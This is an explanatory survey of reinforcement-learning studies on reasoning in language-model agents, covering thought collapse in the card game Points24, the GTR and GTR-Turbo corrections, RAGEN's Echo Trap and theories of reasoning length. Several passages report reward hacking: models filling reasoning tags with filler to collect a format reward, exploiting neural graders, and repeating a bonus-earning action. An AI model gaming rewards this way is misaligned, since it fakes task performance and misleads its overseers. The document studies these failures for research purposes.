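Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA, an open 7-billion-parameter vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text). They first taught it the reply format from examples, then trained it with PPO on ALFWorld and four small games shown as pictures. In NumberLine, the agent moves a number towards a target by adding or subtracting one. In EZPoints and the harder Points24, it builds a formula from playing cards. The fourth game is blackjack.

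PPO has to know how probable each action was, before and after an update. The agent's reply contains much more than the action, so Zhai and colleagues used a weighted sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \;\leftarrow\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the log-probability of the whole reply, and the thoughts account for nearly all of it. In Points24 the thoughts contributed −37.6 on average and the action 0.0. Suppose an update makes each of 50 thought tokens 1% more likely and leaves the action's probability unchanged. The ratio that PPO clips is then $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$, far above a limit of 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the ratio is about 1.16. With $\lambda = 0$ the thoughts drop out of the calculation, and PPO no longer trains them directly.

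On NumberLine, training worked with $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.5 and failed at 0.7 and above or 0.1 and below. The best value also depends on the model. In *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025) tested 0.35 and 0.5 on a navigation task. Qwen2-VL-7B did slightly better with 0.35. Gemma3-4B averaged 55% success with 0.35 and 82% with 0.5, though its results varied widely between runs. The researchers removed $\lambda$ by giving every token its own ratio, so that long thoughts no longer add up to one large number, and reached 98% and 93%.

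Zhai and colleagues also trained agents without reasoning. The table gives success rates in percent, taken from the best point of each training run.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Trained with reasoning | Trained without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 24.8 | 89.4 | 26.9 |
| EZPoints | 23.0 | 50.0 | 29.9 |
| Points24 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 23.1 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| ALFWorld | 17.7 | 21.7 | 16.3 |

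Reasoning made a very large difference in NumberLine. The agent was prompted to read out the current and target numbers before choosing, which left only a simple comparison between them. Reasoning made no difference in blackjack, where luck matters a lot and the agent only chooses between taking a card and stopping. In ALFWorld, reasoning added about five points. In Points24, the hardest of the card games, training did not improve the agent that reasoned.

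### DeepSeek-R1 and the tagged format

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made this kind of training popular. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a first version, R1-Zero, with GRPO on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. R1-Zero answers each question in a single reply, with no environment to act in, and is prompted to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gives equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags.

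DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the reasoning because it wanted to see how the reasoning would develop. It also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning, having found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew to thousands of tokens. But the text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

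The recipe spread quickly. One researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), that R1 might have influenced almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models. *LMM-R1* (2025) applied the tags and the two-part reward to models that read images. *LeTS* (2025) applied a format reward to search agents, which earn 0.1 for a well-formed trajectory and up to 0.9 more for the answer, but nothing if the format is wrong.

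A format reward ignores content, so a model can earn it with filler. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A correct format earned 1 point and a correct answer earned 2. Under the early rules, the model found ways to earn the format point without reasoning, such as repeating the question or writing "thinking process here" between the tags. Xie and colleagues tightened the rules, for example by requiring each tag to appear exactly once and in order. However, they checked the format by matching text patterns, which can catch a known stock phrase but can't judge whether the reasoning is valid.

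Once an agent has learned to use the tags, every attempt in a GRPO group earns the same format point, so the point no longer affects the advantages.

Even so, the reasoning in *Logic-RL* improved. Average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and the replies grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 training steps. The puzzles suit this kind of training because guessing rarely works. With five people there are 32 possible answers and only one is right, so replies that work through the statements get far more reward than replies that don't. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) hypothesizes more generally that reward alone can teach a model to think only if its thoughts already raise its expected reward.

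### Thought collapse in a card game

Points24 seems not to have met that condition. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) returned to the game with the same LLaVA model and training method, and called what they found *thought collapse*.

The picture shows four playing cards, with jacks, queens and kings counting as 10. The agent has to build a formula that uses every card once and equals 24, adding one number, operator or bracket per turn and finishing with an equals sign. An illegal move, such as a number that isn't on the cards, scores −1 and leaves the formula unchanged. Legal moves score 0 until the equals sign, which scores 10 if the formula equals 24 and −1 if it doesn't. The game stops after 20 turns, and some hands have no solution. A formula such as (10−7)×(2+6)= takes 12 turns to enter, and the first 11 score 0.

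As training went on, the agent's thoughts became less varied. Saved copies of the model wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" in quite different game states, and then played 10. The failure also appears in one printed game, where the formula is "(10−" by the fourth turn and every later move is illegal. The picture never changes after that, so the agent should read the same four cards each time.

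| Turn | Cards the agent wrote down | Formula it planned | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10, 7, 6, 2 | (10−7)×(2+6) | 7 (illegal) |
| 5 | 10, 6, 5, 8 | (10−8)×(5+6) | 8 (illegal) |
| 7 | 10, 7, 5, 8 | (10−8)×(5+7) | 8 (illegal) |
| 10 | 10, 5, 7, 9 | (10−7)×5+9 | 7 (illegal) |

The sentences around these entries hardly vary. Three of the four formulas equal 24, so the agent could still produce plausible arithmetic, but for cards it had made up. In an ALFWorld game where the task was to put a keychain in a safe, turn after turn the agent wrote that the image contained no useful information and chose "look".

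Other researchers later found related failures in agents that read text. *RAGEN* (April 2025) described one and named it the Echo Trap, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) introduced the term *template collapse* for reasoning that varies in wording but hardly depends on the input.

### Why the reasoning decays

Wei and colleagues first checked whether the model was too small or the training too short. They trained both 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter LLaVA models and doubled the training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps. Both models collapsed in much the same way, and neither recovered with the extra training. In the main evaluation, the 7-billion model solved 3.0% of games before reinforcement learning and 2.5% after it. Its average score of −12.95 amounts to roughly twelve illegal moves per game.

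They concluded that the reasoning degrades because the reward depends only on the action. The action is based on a longer piece of reasoning, which goes unevaluated. In long games with many possible states, the errors then build up.

Training still changes the thoughts, because the reward for each move also applies to the thought behind it. The agent almost never wins, so it rarely gets the 10-point reward, and nearly all its feedback concerns whether moves were legal. A crude habit can produce legal moves fairly often. Four cards from a standard pack include at least one worth 10 about 78% of the time, compared with 28% for any other given number. This may be why the agent settled on 10, although Wei and colleagues did not test the idea.

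*FrameThinker* (2025) describes a similar decay in a model that answers questions about videos. An early version of the training gave the model a bonus every time it used a certain action, whether or not its final answer was right. The model learned to keep using the action, and its reasoning shrank to repeated phrases such as "I need to first".

The two LLaVA runs are limited evidence that training destroys good reasoning, because a model that wins 3% of games has little good reasoning to destroy. The follow-up study, *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is more convincing because it started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model that solved 22.0% of games before reinforcement learning. After 30,000 steps with rewards only from the game, the model solved 3.5%.

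Rewarding only actions does not always lead to collapse. Wei and colleagues rarely saw it in NumberLine, EZPoints or blackjack, which are short games with few possible moves. A newer model trained with plain PPO reached a 75.0% success rate on a test of operating Android phones. Collapse seems most likely in long games that the agent seldom wins.

### Correcting each thought during training

*GTR* (Guided Thought Reinforcement) counters the degradation by having a second model rewrite the agent's thoughts as it plays during training.

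1. The agent looks at the picture, writes a thought and a move, and the game responds as usual.
2. A *corrector*, GPT-4o, receives the picture, the formula so far and the agent's thought. It checks whether the thought reads the cards correctly, whether the planned formula works, and whether the move fits the plan. It can also run a Python function that lists every formula making 24 from the cards it sees.
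3. If the thought is wrong, the corrector writes a better one, $\hat z$. The move that the agent already played still stands.
4. PPO trains the moves with the game's rewards, while a supervised loss trains the agent to write the corrected thought:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(x, a) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, \hat z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x,\hat z) = -\sum_l \log \pi_\theta(\hat z_l \mid x, \hat z_{<l}).$$

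5. The corrections go into a pool that grows throughout training, and each update draws a sample from the whole pool.

The supervised loss falls as the agent gives a higher probability to each token of the corrected thought. In Points24, PPO also trains the thoughts, with a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$. *GTR* pools the corrections using an older imitation method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), because PPO discards its data after every update and an agent that imitated only the latest corrections would tend to forget the earlier ones. *GTR* also rewards a valid format, discourages repetition, and ends games that the agent can no longer win.

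| Agent in Points24 | Games solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | −15.30 |
| Trained with game rewards only | 2.5% | −12.95 |
| Trained only to imitate corrected thoughts | 11.0% | −2.88 |
| GPT-4o playing by itself | 2.5% | −6.35 |
| GPT-4o playing with the Python function | 13.5% | −3.59 |
| *GTR* | 17.5% | −2.17 |

*GTR* also helped where thoughts had not collapsed. In EZPoints, it raised the success rate to 94.5%, compared with 48.0% with game rewards alone. In ALFWorld, Wei and colleagues removed the written descriptions of each scene so that the agent had to rely on the images. The best success rate during training was 17% with *GTR* and 4% with game rewards alone.

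A simpler approach is to have a second model score each thought and add that score to the reward. When Wei and colleagues tried this, the agent's average game score rose somewhat, but it solved no more games. An agent can raise its game score in Points24 just by making fewer illegal moves. Scoring a thought also gives the agent much less to learn from than correcting it, since a corrected thought contains the right cards and a working formula. And when the agent hardly ever writes a good thought, high scores have little to reinforce.

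Other kinds of scoring may still work. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies a score for the reasoning by a score for the answer, so a right answer with empty reasoning earns nothing from either score. In one version of the 24 game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), the agent loses 1.5 points for misreading the cards, an error that can be checked exactly. *VAGEN* rewards agents for describing the state accurately.

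Other variations on *GTR* also did worse. When Wei and colleagues gradually phased out the imitation of corrected thoughts, progress stalled and some of the collapse returned. Without the pool, the agent improved early and then levelled off. The agent also did poorly when it was trained to imitate the corrector's moves as well as the corrector's thoughts, partly because GPT-4o sometimes approved a move that didn't match the thought before it.

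### Better reasoning, or answers from a teacher?

Unlike the agent, the corrector has a program that solves the game. *GTR* might work mainly because it passes on the program's solutions, and much of the evidence supports this explanation. When Wei and colleagues took the Python function away from GPT-4o, the agent did not improve. In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei and colleagues report that success fell to 6.5% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the corrector, and to zero with a 7-billion-parameter corrector, which failed to give valid guidance. In the table above, imitation without any game rewards accounts for 8 of the 14.5 points that LLaVA gained.

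The corrector is instructed to work out the next symbol and then write the correct thought, and thoughts in this game usually end by naming the symbol to add. Zhai and colleagues had found that the action is almost certain once the thought is written. An agent that learns to write the corrected thought has therefore, in effect, also learned the correct move, which makes it hard to tell learning to reason from copying a good player.

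Wei and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning must have added something, because the trained agent had a higher success rate than its teacher, 17.5% to 13.5%. That is plausible, but a four-point lead at these rates could be chance unless each agent played about 600 test games. The lead over pure imitation, 17.5% to 11.0%, is somewhat better evidence.

*GTR-Turbo* needs no outside teacher during reinforcement learning. After each update, it saves a copy of the agent and merges all the copies so far into one model, mostly by averaging their parameters. The merging method drops small changes and leaves out those that go in the opposite direction from the majority. In a test on the saved copies from one training run, the merged model played better and more steadily than the latest copy, so it can serve as a teacher.

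There are two versions. In one, the merged model writes its own thought for each state, and the agent learns to imitate it. In the other, the agent writes the thought and the merged model only calculates how probable each of its tokens is. The reward for the turn then falls by

$$\max\Big(0,\ \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z_l) - \log \pi_{\text{merged}}(z_l)\big]\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the thought and each probability depends on the text before it. The agent pays a penalty for thoughts that it finds more likely than the merged model does. This version is faster because the teacher doesn't have to write anything.

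| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Points24 | Games solved | Time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.0% | – | – |
| Game rewards only | 3.5% | 86 hours | none |
| *GTR* with GPT-4o | 44.5% | 191 hours | $308 |
| *GTR-Turbo*, imitation | 48.0% | 168 hours | $217 |
| *GTR-Turbo*, penalty | 53.5% | 89 hours | $115 |

So an agent can avoid thought collapse and improve a great deal without a teacher that has the solutions, though outside knowledge still helps. *GTR* learned faster at the start, and in ALFWorld, where GPT-4o is much stronger than the agent, it finished at 16%, compared with 15% and 12% for the two versions of *GTR-Turbo*. *GTR-Turbo* also used some outside knowledge, since its starting model had learned Points24 from examples labelled by a solver program.

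These results also complicate the original explanation. Nothing in *GTR-Turbo* checks whether a thought is true. The merged model has no access to the solution, and the penalty measures only how far the agent has drifted from an average of its earlier versions. Yet the reasoning did not collapse, and GPT-5.2 judged it better than the reasoning of an agent held to a fixed copy of the starting model, which also did not improve steadily. Apparently, to keep its reasoning from degrading, the agent needs to be held close to a reference model that improves as it does, but this model need not check whether the reasoning is correct.

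Wei and colleagues warn that the method can fail when the starting model wins less than 5% of games, and they recommend a stronger outside teacher in that case. The LLaVA model in which they first described thought collapse started with a win rate of 3%.

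## April 2025: reasoning length tracked in training and compared with no-reasoning agents

Wei and colleagues described what collapsing agents wrote. A month later, in RAGEN, Wang and colleagues also measured how much their agents wrote, by counting the tokens in the output as training went on. The output became much shorter. The team also trained matching agents that output only actions, and on Sokoban the agents that reasoned did no better than the action-only agents. These results are easy to overinterpret because the token counts include more than reasoning and some of the gaps in score are very small.

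### Training on whole trajectories

RAGEN is a software system for training agents, and StarPO (State-Thinking-Actions-Reward Policy Optimization) is the method it uses. Reinforcement learning on language models had mostly rewarded a single reply to a single prompt. StarPO maximizes the expected reward of a whole trajectory $\tau$,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards from every turn. Replies follow the tagged format of the Sokoban example, with its penalty of 0.1 for missing tags. Either PPO or GRPO can carry out the updates. With GRPO, a sentence in the first turn shares the credit for a move in the fifth.

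Wang and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the bandit, Sokoban and FrozenLake tasks. WebShop needed the 3-billion-parameter version. In each round of training, the agent made 16 attempts at each of 8 starting positions. Each attempt had a limit of five turns and ten moves, and training ran for up to 200 rounds. The tests used 256 fixed prompts per task.

The number of moves allowed per turn made a large difference. Sokoban agents solved 12.11% of puzzles with one move per turn, 33.59% with up to six, and 22.27% with up to seven. Wang and colleagues think that allowing more moves gives agents room to plan, but that overly long sequences make the feedback too noisy.

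### The Echo Trap

With plain StarPO, agents on the bandit task and Sokoban improved at first and then got worse. The decline began later with PPO than with GRPO. On FrozenLake, GRPO was more stable, perhaps because random slips make it hard for PPO's critic to predict future reward. Both algorithms did well on WebShop, where the agent already scored high at the start.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent's early and late replies in the bandit task. Before training, one reply associated Dragon with patience and strength, while another guessed from the names that Phoenix would give higher rewards. By step 150, the replies were nearly identical. A typical one began "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason. Wang and colleagues called this failure the Echo Trap. The agent learns from its own output, so phrases that happened to earn a reward become more common, the agent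 explores less, and its performance eventually falls.

An agent that has learned that Dragon is the better arm has little left to work out, so repetition isn't a fault in itself in this task. The examples show that repetitive wording and falling performance occur together, but not that the wording causes the fall.

The researchers looked for measurements that could give early warning of a collapse. These included the spread (standard deviation) of rewards from attempts at the same prompt and the size of the gradient, which determines how the parameters change in an update. The table gives the approximate training steps at which these measurements changed in the PPO runs.

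| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient starts to spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | lowest at 70 | peaks at 120 | 170 |
| FrozenLake | drops at 40 | collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Sokoban | collapses at 10 | collapses at 10 | 110 |

The spread was a useful warning sign on the bandit and FrozenLake tasks, but in Sokoban it fell at the same time as the average. Once the gradient spiked, the agent was unlikely to recover.

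The third measurement is entropy, which fell steadily when training went well and often changed erratically when reasoning collapsed. This pattern doesn't hold for every agent. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained to operate computers, phones and browser games from screenshots. Its entropy often rose along with its rewards during training, which the report attributes to the need to keep exploring in varied environments.

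A small spread in rewards can be harmful in GRPO. When attempts at a puzzle all fail in nearly the same way, their rewards may differ only by a few move penalties, and GRPO magnifies these differences when it divides by the standard deviation. A format penalty can dominate a group of failures for the same reason.

StarPO-S, the stabilized version, trains only on the prompts with the most varied outcomes. It measures each starting position $s_0$ by

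$$U(s_0) = \operatorname{Std}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0)}[R(\tau)],$$

and by default keeps the top quarter. With 8 prompts per round, that leaves 2 prompts and 32 attempts. This goes further than *DAPO*, which discards only groups whose results are all the same. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping three quarters of the prompts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. StarPO-S also drops the KL penalty and raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.10 can now rise to 0.128 before its gain stops, instead of 0.12. Each of these two changes also delayed collapse when the researchers tested it separately.

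The filter made less difference on WebShop, where outcomes already varied a lot. On Sokoban, StarPO-S made training steadier, but the agent still solved only about one puzzle in five.

### The scores with and without reasoning

For the no-reasoning comparison, Wang and colleagues trained separate agents with StarPO-S. In the bandit task, the agents learned to choose between Teacher and Engineer and were then tested on Librarian and Trader. Engineer and Trader sound riskier and give higher rewards on average. A second version reversed these associations, so the names suggested the wrong choice. The agents trained on Sokoban were also tested on three unfamiliar tasks: the same puzzle drawn with different symbols, a larger grid with two boxes, and FrozenLake.

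| Trained on | Tested on | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Bandit | 100% | 81.25% | 7.7 |
| Bandit | Bandit, associations reversed | 67.58% | 56.25% | 2.7 |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.48% | 20.73% | 0.2 |
| Sokoban | Sokoban, new symbols | 18.75% | 26.17% | −2.0 |
| Sokoban | Sokoban, larger grid | 2.34% | 2.73% | −0.3 |
| Sokoban | FrozenLake | 19.92% | 19.53% | 0.1 |

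The last column is not in the study. It follows from the size of the test. If two agents succeed at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ prompts each, the standard error of the gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For the new symbols, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{(0.152+0.193)/256} \approx 0.037$, so the gap of 7.4 points is about two standard errors. If the agents were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Across the four tests of the Sokoban agents, there would be about a one in six chance of at least one such gap. The no-reasoning agent's advantage on new symbols is therefore weak evidence that reasoning hurts. On ordinary Sokoban, the gap is about two puzzles out of 256.

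The bandit results favour reasoning more clearly, but the test only repeats one choice between two job titles. Its 256 prompts therefore provide good evidence of how these two agents make that choice, but much less of how they would treat other names. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. Elsewhere in RAGEN, changing the number of moves per turn shifted the Sokoban score by more than 20 points, while reasoning shifted it by less than one.

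The lack of a gap on Sokoban could mean that the puzzle doesn't require written reasoning, or that this small model never learned to reason about it well. An imitation experiment supports the first explanation. Wang and colleagues used systematic search to solve 1,000 puzzles, then trained a model to reproduce the moves without any reasoning. It solved 74.6% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 20.3% for StarPO-S. A model can evidently play this version of Sokoban fairly well without written reasoning if it has good examples to learn from. On FrozenLake, where luck limits every agent, imitation scored 23% and StarPO-S 21.8%.

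### What the token counts include

The study's table of reasoning lengths gives these averages:

| Task and agent | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, with reasoning | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Bandit, without reasoning | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Reversed bandit, with reasoning | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Reversed bandit, without reasoning | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Sokoban, with reasoning | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 |
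| Sokoban, without reasoning | 68.6 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

The heading labels these figures as the lengths of the reasoning blocks, but the agents without reasoning have counts of 12 to 69 tokens, so the figures must include other text, such as the tags and the moves. Another table lists the same 89.5 as the length of the agent's whole response. The study also defines response length per attempt, so a Sokoban figure covers all the turns in a game.

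Subtracting the no-reasoning agent's token count gives a rough estimate of reasoning length. It falls from 53 to 5 tokens on the bandit, from 56 to 18 on the reversed bandit, and from 239 to 30 on Sokoban. The Sokoban estimate is the least certain, because an agent that uses up its ten moves in fewer turns also writes less. But the decline is too large to result from how the tokens were counted, and the number of turns can't explain it on the bandit, which has only one turn.

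Five tokens leave room for almost no reasoning, yet the reasoning agent scored 100% on the bandit. If that score comes from late in training, the agent can hardly have worked out its choice in so little text. Reasoning may instead have helped earlier in training, by leading the agent to try the riskier arm for a reason that also applied when the arms had other names. Removing the remaining reasoning text at test time would help to show whether the agent still needs it.

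Shorter output did not necessarily mean worse play. In the study's comparison with larger models, the trained 0.5-billion-parameter agent solved 20.70% of Sokoban puzzles. Qwen2.5-72B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters but was not trained on the task, solved 19.53% and wrote twice as much.

### Does sparse, delayed reward explain the decline?

Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning fades because rewards in multi-turn tasks are sparse and come late. A muddled plan followed by lucky moves can get the same reward as a careful plan. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) also challenges the usual practice of giving reasoning and action tokens the same weight in an update.

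Sparse, delayed reward is a good explanation for why training fails to improve the reasoning, but a weaker one for why the reasoning gets shorter. There is no obvious reason why a reward that doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning would shorten it.

The clearest counterexample in RAGEN is the bandit task, which has a single turn and an immediate reward. By the estimate above, reasoning in that task shrank by about 90%, slightly more than in Sokoban. Sokoban's reward is also less sparse than the explanation assumes, because it includes a penalty for every move and a point for a box on a target. But the penalty is the same for good and bad moves, so most of the useful feedback still depends on moving a box onto a target.

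*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test, in which the timing of the reward stayed the same. A model trained by playing tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. It received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In one version, which used that reward directly as the advantage, the reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the model wrote little more than its move.

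The other version subtracted a running average $b$ for each game and each player's role:

$$A = R - b_{\text{game, role}}.$$

If the player who moves first wins 60% of games and loses the rest, the average reward is 0.2 for that role and −0.2 for the opponent's. Subtracting these averages gives a win an advantage of 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier position. With this correction, the reasoning stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters long. The score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47% with the correction and fell from 44% to 40% without it.

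Both versions had the same sparse, delayed reward, so that kind of reward does not by itself make reasoning disappear. Liu and colleagues blame the noise in the updates, which their correction reduces. That explanation fits RAGEN's finding that PPO, which uses a critic, collapsed later than GRPO on two of the puzzles. But noise alone doesn't explain why the reasoning became shorter rather than longer.

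Something else must determine the direction, and it may be the averaging of updates over the length of a reply. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this effect in PPO. Suppose a reply of $T$ tokens ends with a reward $R$, and its average loss, which training is designed to minimize, is proportional to $-R/T$.

| Reward | Loss at 100 tokens | Loss at 200 tokens | Length that training favours |
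|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | longer |
| +1 | −0.010 | −0.005 | shorter |

A model that mostly fails would then tend towards longer replies, and one that mostly succeeds towards shorter ones. In an experiment on four olympiad problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote longer replies as its loss fell. This small experiment shows that reply length and loss are correlated, but it is weaker evidence that one drives the other.

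RAGEN also divides by length, and its bandit results fit this account, since the agent soon succeeds most of the time. Its Sokoban results fit poorly, because about four in five attempts fail. The averaging should if anything favour longer output, but the output shrank to less than a third of its original length. In *SPIRAL*, the reasoning vanished even though the updates did not divide by length.

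Length limits may have contributed to the fall in reasoning length in RAGEN. The prompt states a maximum response length, and a reply that reached it before giving an answer would lose its moves and the 0.1 for format. Wang and colleagues mention format penalties as a way to encourage reasoning, but reasoning length fell while this penalty was in force.

### When reward alone makes thinking worthwhile

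Two months after RAGEN, *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* offered a more general account. It adds thinking to the *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. In the resulting *thought MDP*, the agent has a world state $s$ and a thought state $z$, which for a language model is the reasoning it has written so far. At each step, the agent either acts, which can change $s$ and earn a reward, or thinks, which changes only $z$ and earns no reward. This is close to ReAct's enlarged set of actions, but it also accounts for time by multiplying later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 at each step.

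Let $v(s,z)$ be the reward that the agent can expect from its current position, given how it now behaves. If a thought would change $z$ to $z'$, an update that improves the policy chooses to think when

$$\gamma\, v(s,z') > \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, v(s',z) \,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state after action $a$. The left side is the value of thinking first, and the right side is the value of the best immediate action. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the agent can expect 0.5 if it acts now and 0.8 if it acts after a useful thought. Thinking is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, so the agent learns to think. If practice later raises the value of acting at once to 0.75, thinking no longer pays.

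The paper also proves that the best possible policy never thinks. If a policy thinks for $k$ steps and then acts, a better one takes the same action immediately and avoids the discount of $\gamma^k$. Thinking therefore helps an agent only while its immediate choices are still poor, and only if it already has better behaviour that a thought can bring out. Whether it does depends on what it learned before reinforcement learning began.

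In a small example of the whole cycle, an agent in a row of ten squares walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch thought states before walking. After four rounds, it goes directly to the goal from nearby squares but still thinks when it is far away, and after ten it no longer thinks at all.

The pattern was similar in RAGEN's bandit task. Reasoning was associated with better choices, then became shorter once the agent could name the better arm directly. In Sokoban, by contrast, the agent never learned to solve most puzzles, with or without reasoning, so reasoning probably added too little to the expected reward for training to preserve it.

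Some of the theory's assumptions don't match RAGEN. The proof requires rewards that are never negative, because an agent could otherwise think just to delay a penalty, but Sokoban penalizes every move. More important, thinking lowers the return in the theory only because $\gamma$ is below 1, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1. With that setting, the agent has no reason to prefer acting at once over thinking first and then taking the same action. So the theory explains why reasoning can become unnecessary, but not why it disappeared from RAGEN's agents.

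### Why reasoning can stay longer than it needs to be

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, start from the opposite observation, that models trained on mathematics often write far too much. (This is a different team from the Zhai and colleagues who trained LLaVA.) They treat a problem as needing $K$ successful steps. At each point the model can attempt a step (which succeeds with probability $p$), write something that makes no progress, or stop. It earns 1 if it has completed at least $K$ steps when it stops and 0 otherwise, however long it took.

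The paper proves that under such a reward, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal. The proof modifies any policy that sometimes stops too early so that it keeps trying until it has $K$ advances. The new policy always succeeds eventually, so it beats the old one.

But this new policy could stop as soon as it makes the last advance it needs. It would then be certain to succeed, after a finite average of $K/p$ attempts (six if $K=3$ and $p=0.5$), which contradicts the theorem. The theorem holds only if the model can't tell how much progress it has made, so that another attempt always adds a little to its chance of success.

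Without that restriction, a weaker claim still holds. A correct answer earns the same reward after six steps as after 600, so an outcome reward with no length penalty allows overlong reasoning but doesn't force it. This is compatible with the decline in reasoning length in RAGEN, since such a reward also gives no incentive to keep reasoning long.

The same study measured how much surplus reasoning can build up. The researchers took correct solutions from four reasoning models, cut them off after each step, and made the model answer immediately. On average, the models could lose the last 61% to 93% of their steps and still answer correctly. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the shortened reasoning instead, the range was 31% to 60%. These figures probably overstate the waste somewhat, because the method counts the earliest point at which a forced answer is right, even if that answer is a lucky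 guess. A model may also need the later steps to confirm its answer before relying on it.

Even so, harder problems required more reasoning. On the easiest competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps before it could give the right answer, and on the hardest it needed 19.

### Why length grows in mathematics and shrinks in simple agent tasks

In mathematics, a model usually can't learn to answer without intermediate steps, because each problem is new and the model can do only so much calculation before it writes the first token of an answer. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* demonstrates this with sums of five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right total 5% of the time when it answered directly and 96% when the prompt already contained the intermediate sums. The researchers supplied those sums, so the gain may be larger than the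 model's own reasoning would produce. Reinforcement learning on such problems favours replies that contain the steps, and a reward based only on the outcome doesn't remove unnecessary ones, which may be why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning grew so long.

In a bandit, the agent chooses between two words, and the same one is right every time. Many steps in other agent tasks are nearly as simple. And where a mathematician would have to derive missing information, an agent can often get it from the environment, for example by pressing a button to see what it does.

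If this explanation is right, reasoning should also shrink in mathematics when the model doesn't have to work out the answer. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this situation in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*. They gave small models a mathematics problem with five solutions written by another model, and trained them with GRPO to give the final answer. Replies quickly got shorter at all three model sizes, and the models often filled the reasoning block with placeholder text copied from the instructions. Versions trained without reasoning did only slightly worse. On one benchmark, the largest model answered 79.2% of problems correctly, and for 75.6% of all problems it got the correct answer by copying one of the five it was given. Qi and colleagues suggest that the candidate solutions made detailed reasoning less useful. The subject was still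 mathematics and the reward still depended on the final answer, so this strongly supports the idea that the length of reasoning depends on its usefulness.

Other tasks fall between these extremes. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains models to write very long texts, the length of the reasoning stabilized. Once the model had planned enough to write well, further reasoning amounted to drafting paragraphs in advance, which left less space for the text itself.

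The reward can also make replies longer or shorter on the same task. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that replies shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. The paper's method adds rewards based on written criteria and a penalty for length, and with both, length stayed steady. Without the penalty, replies grew longer until training became unstable, with no matching gain in correct answers. Longer reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign of better reasoning, and shorter reasoning in RAGEN did not always mean worse play.

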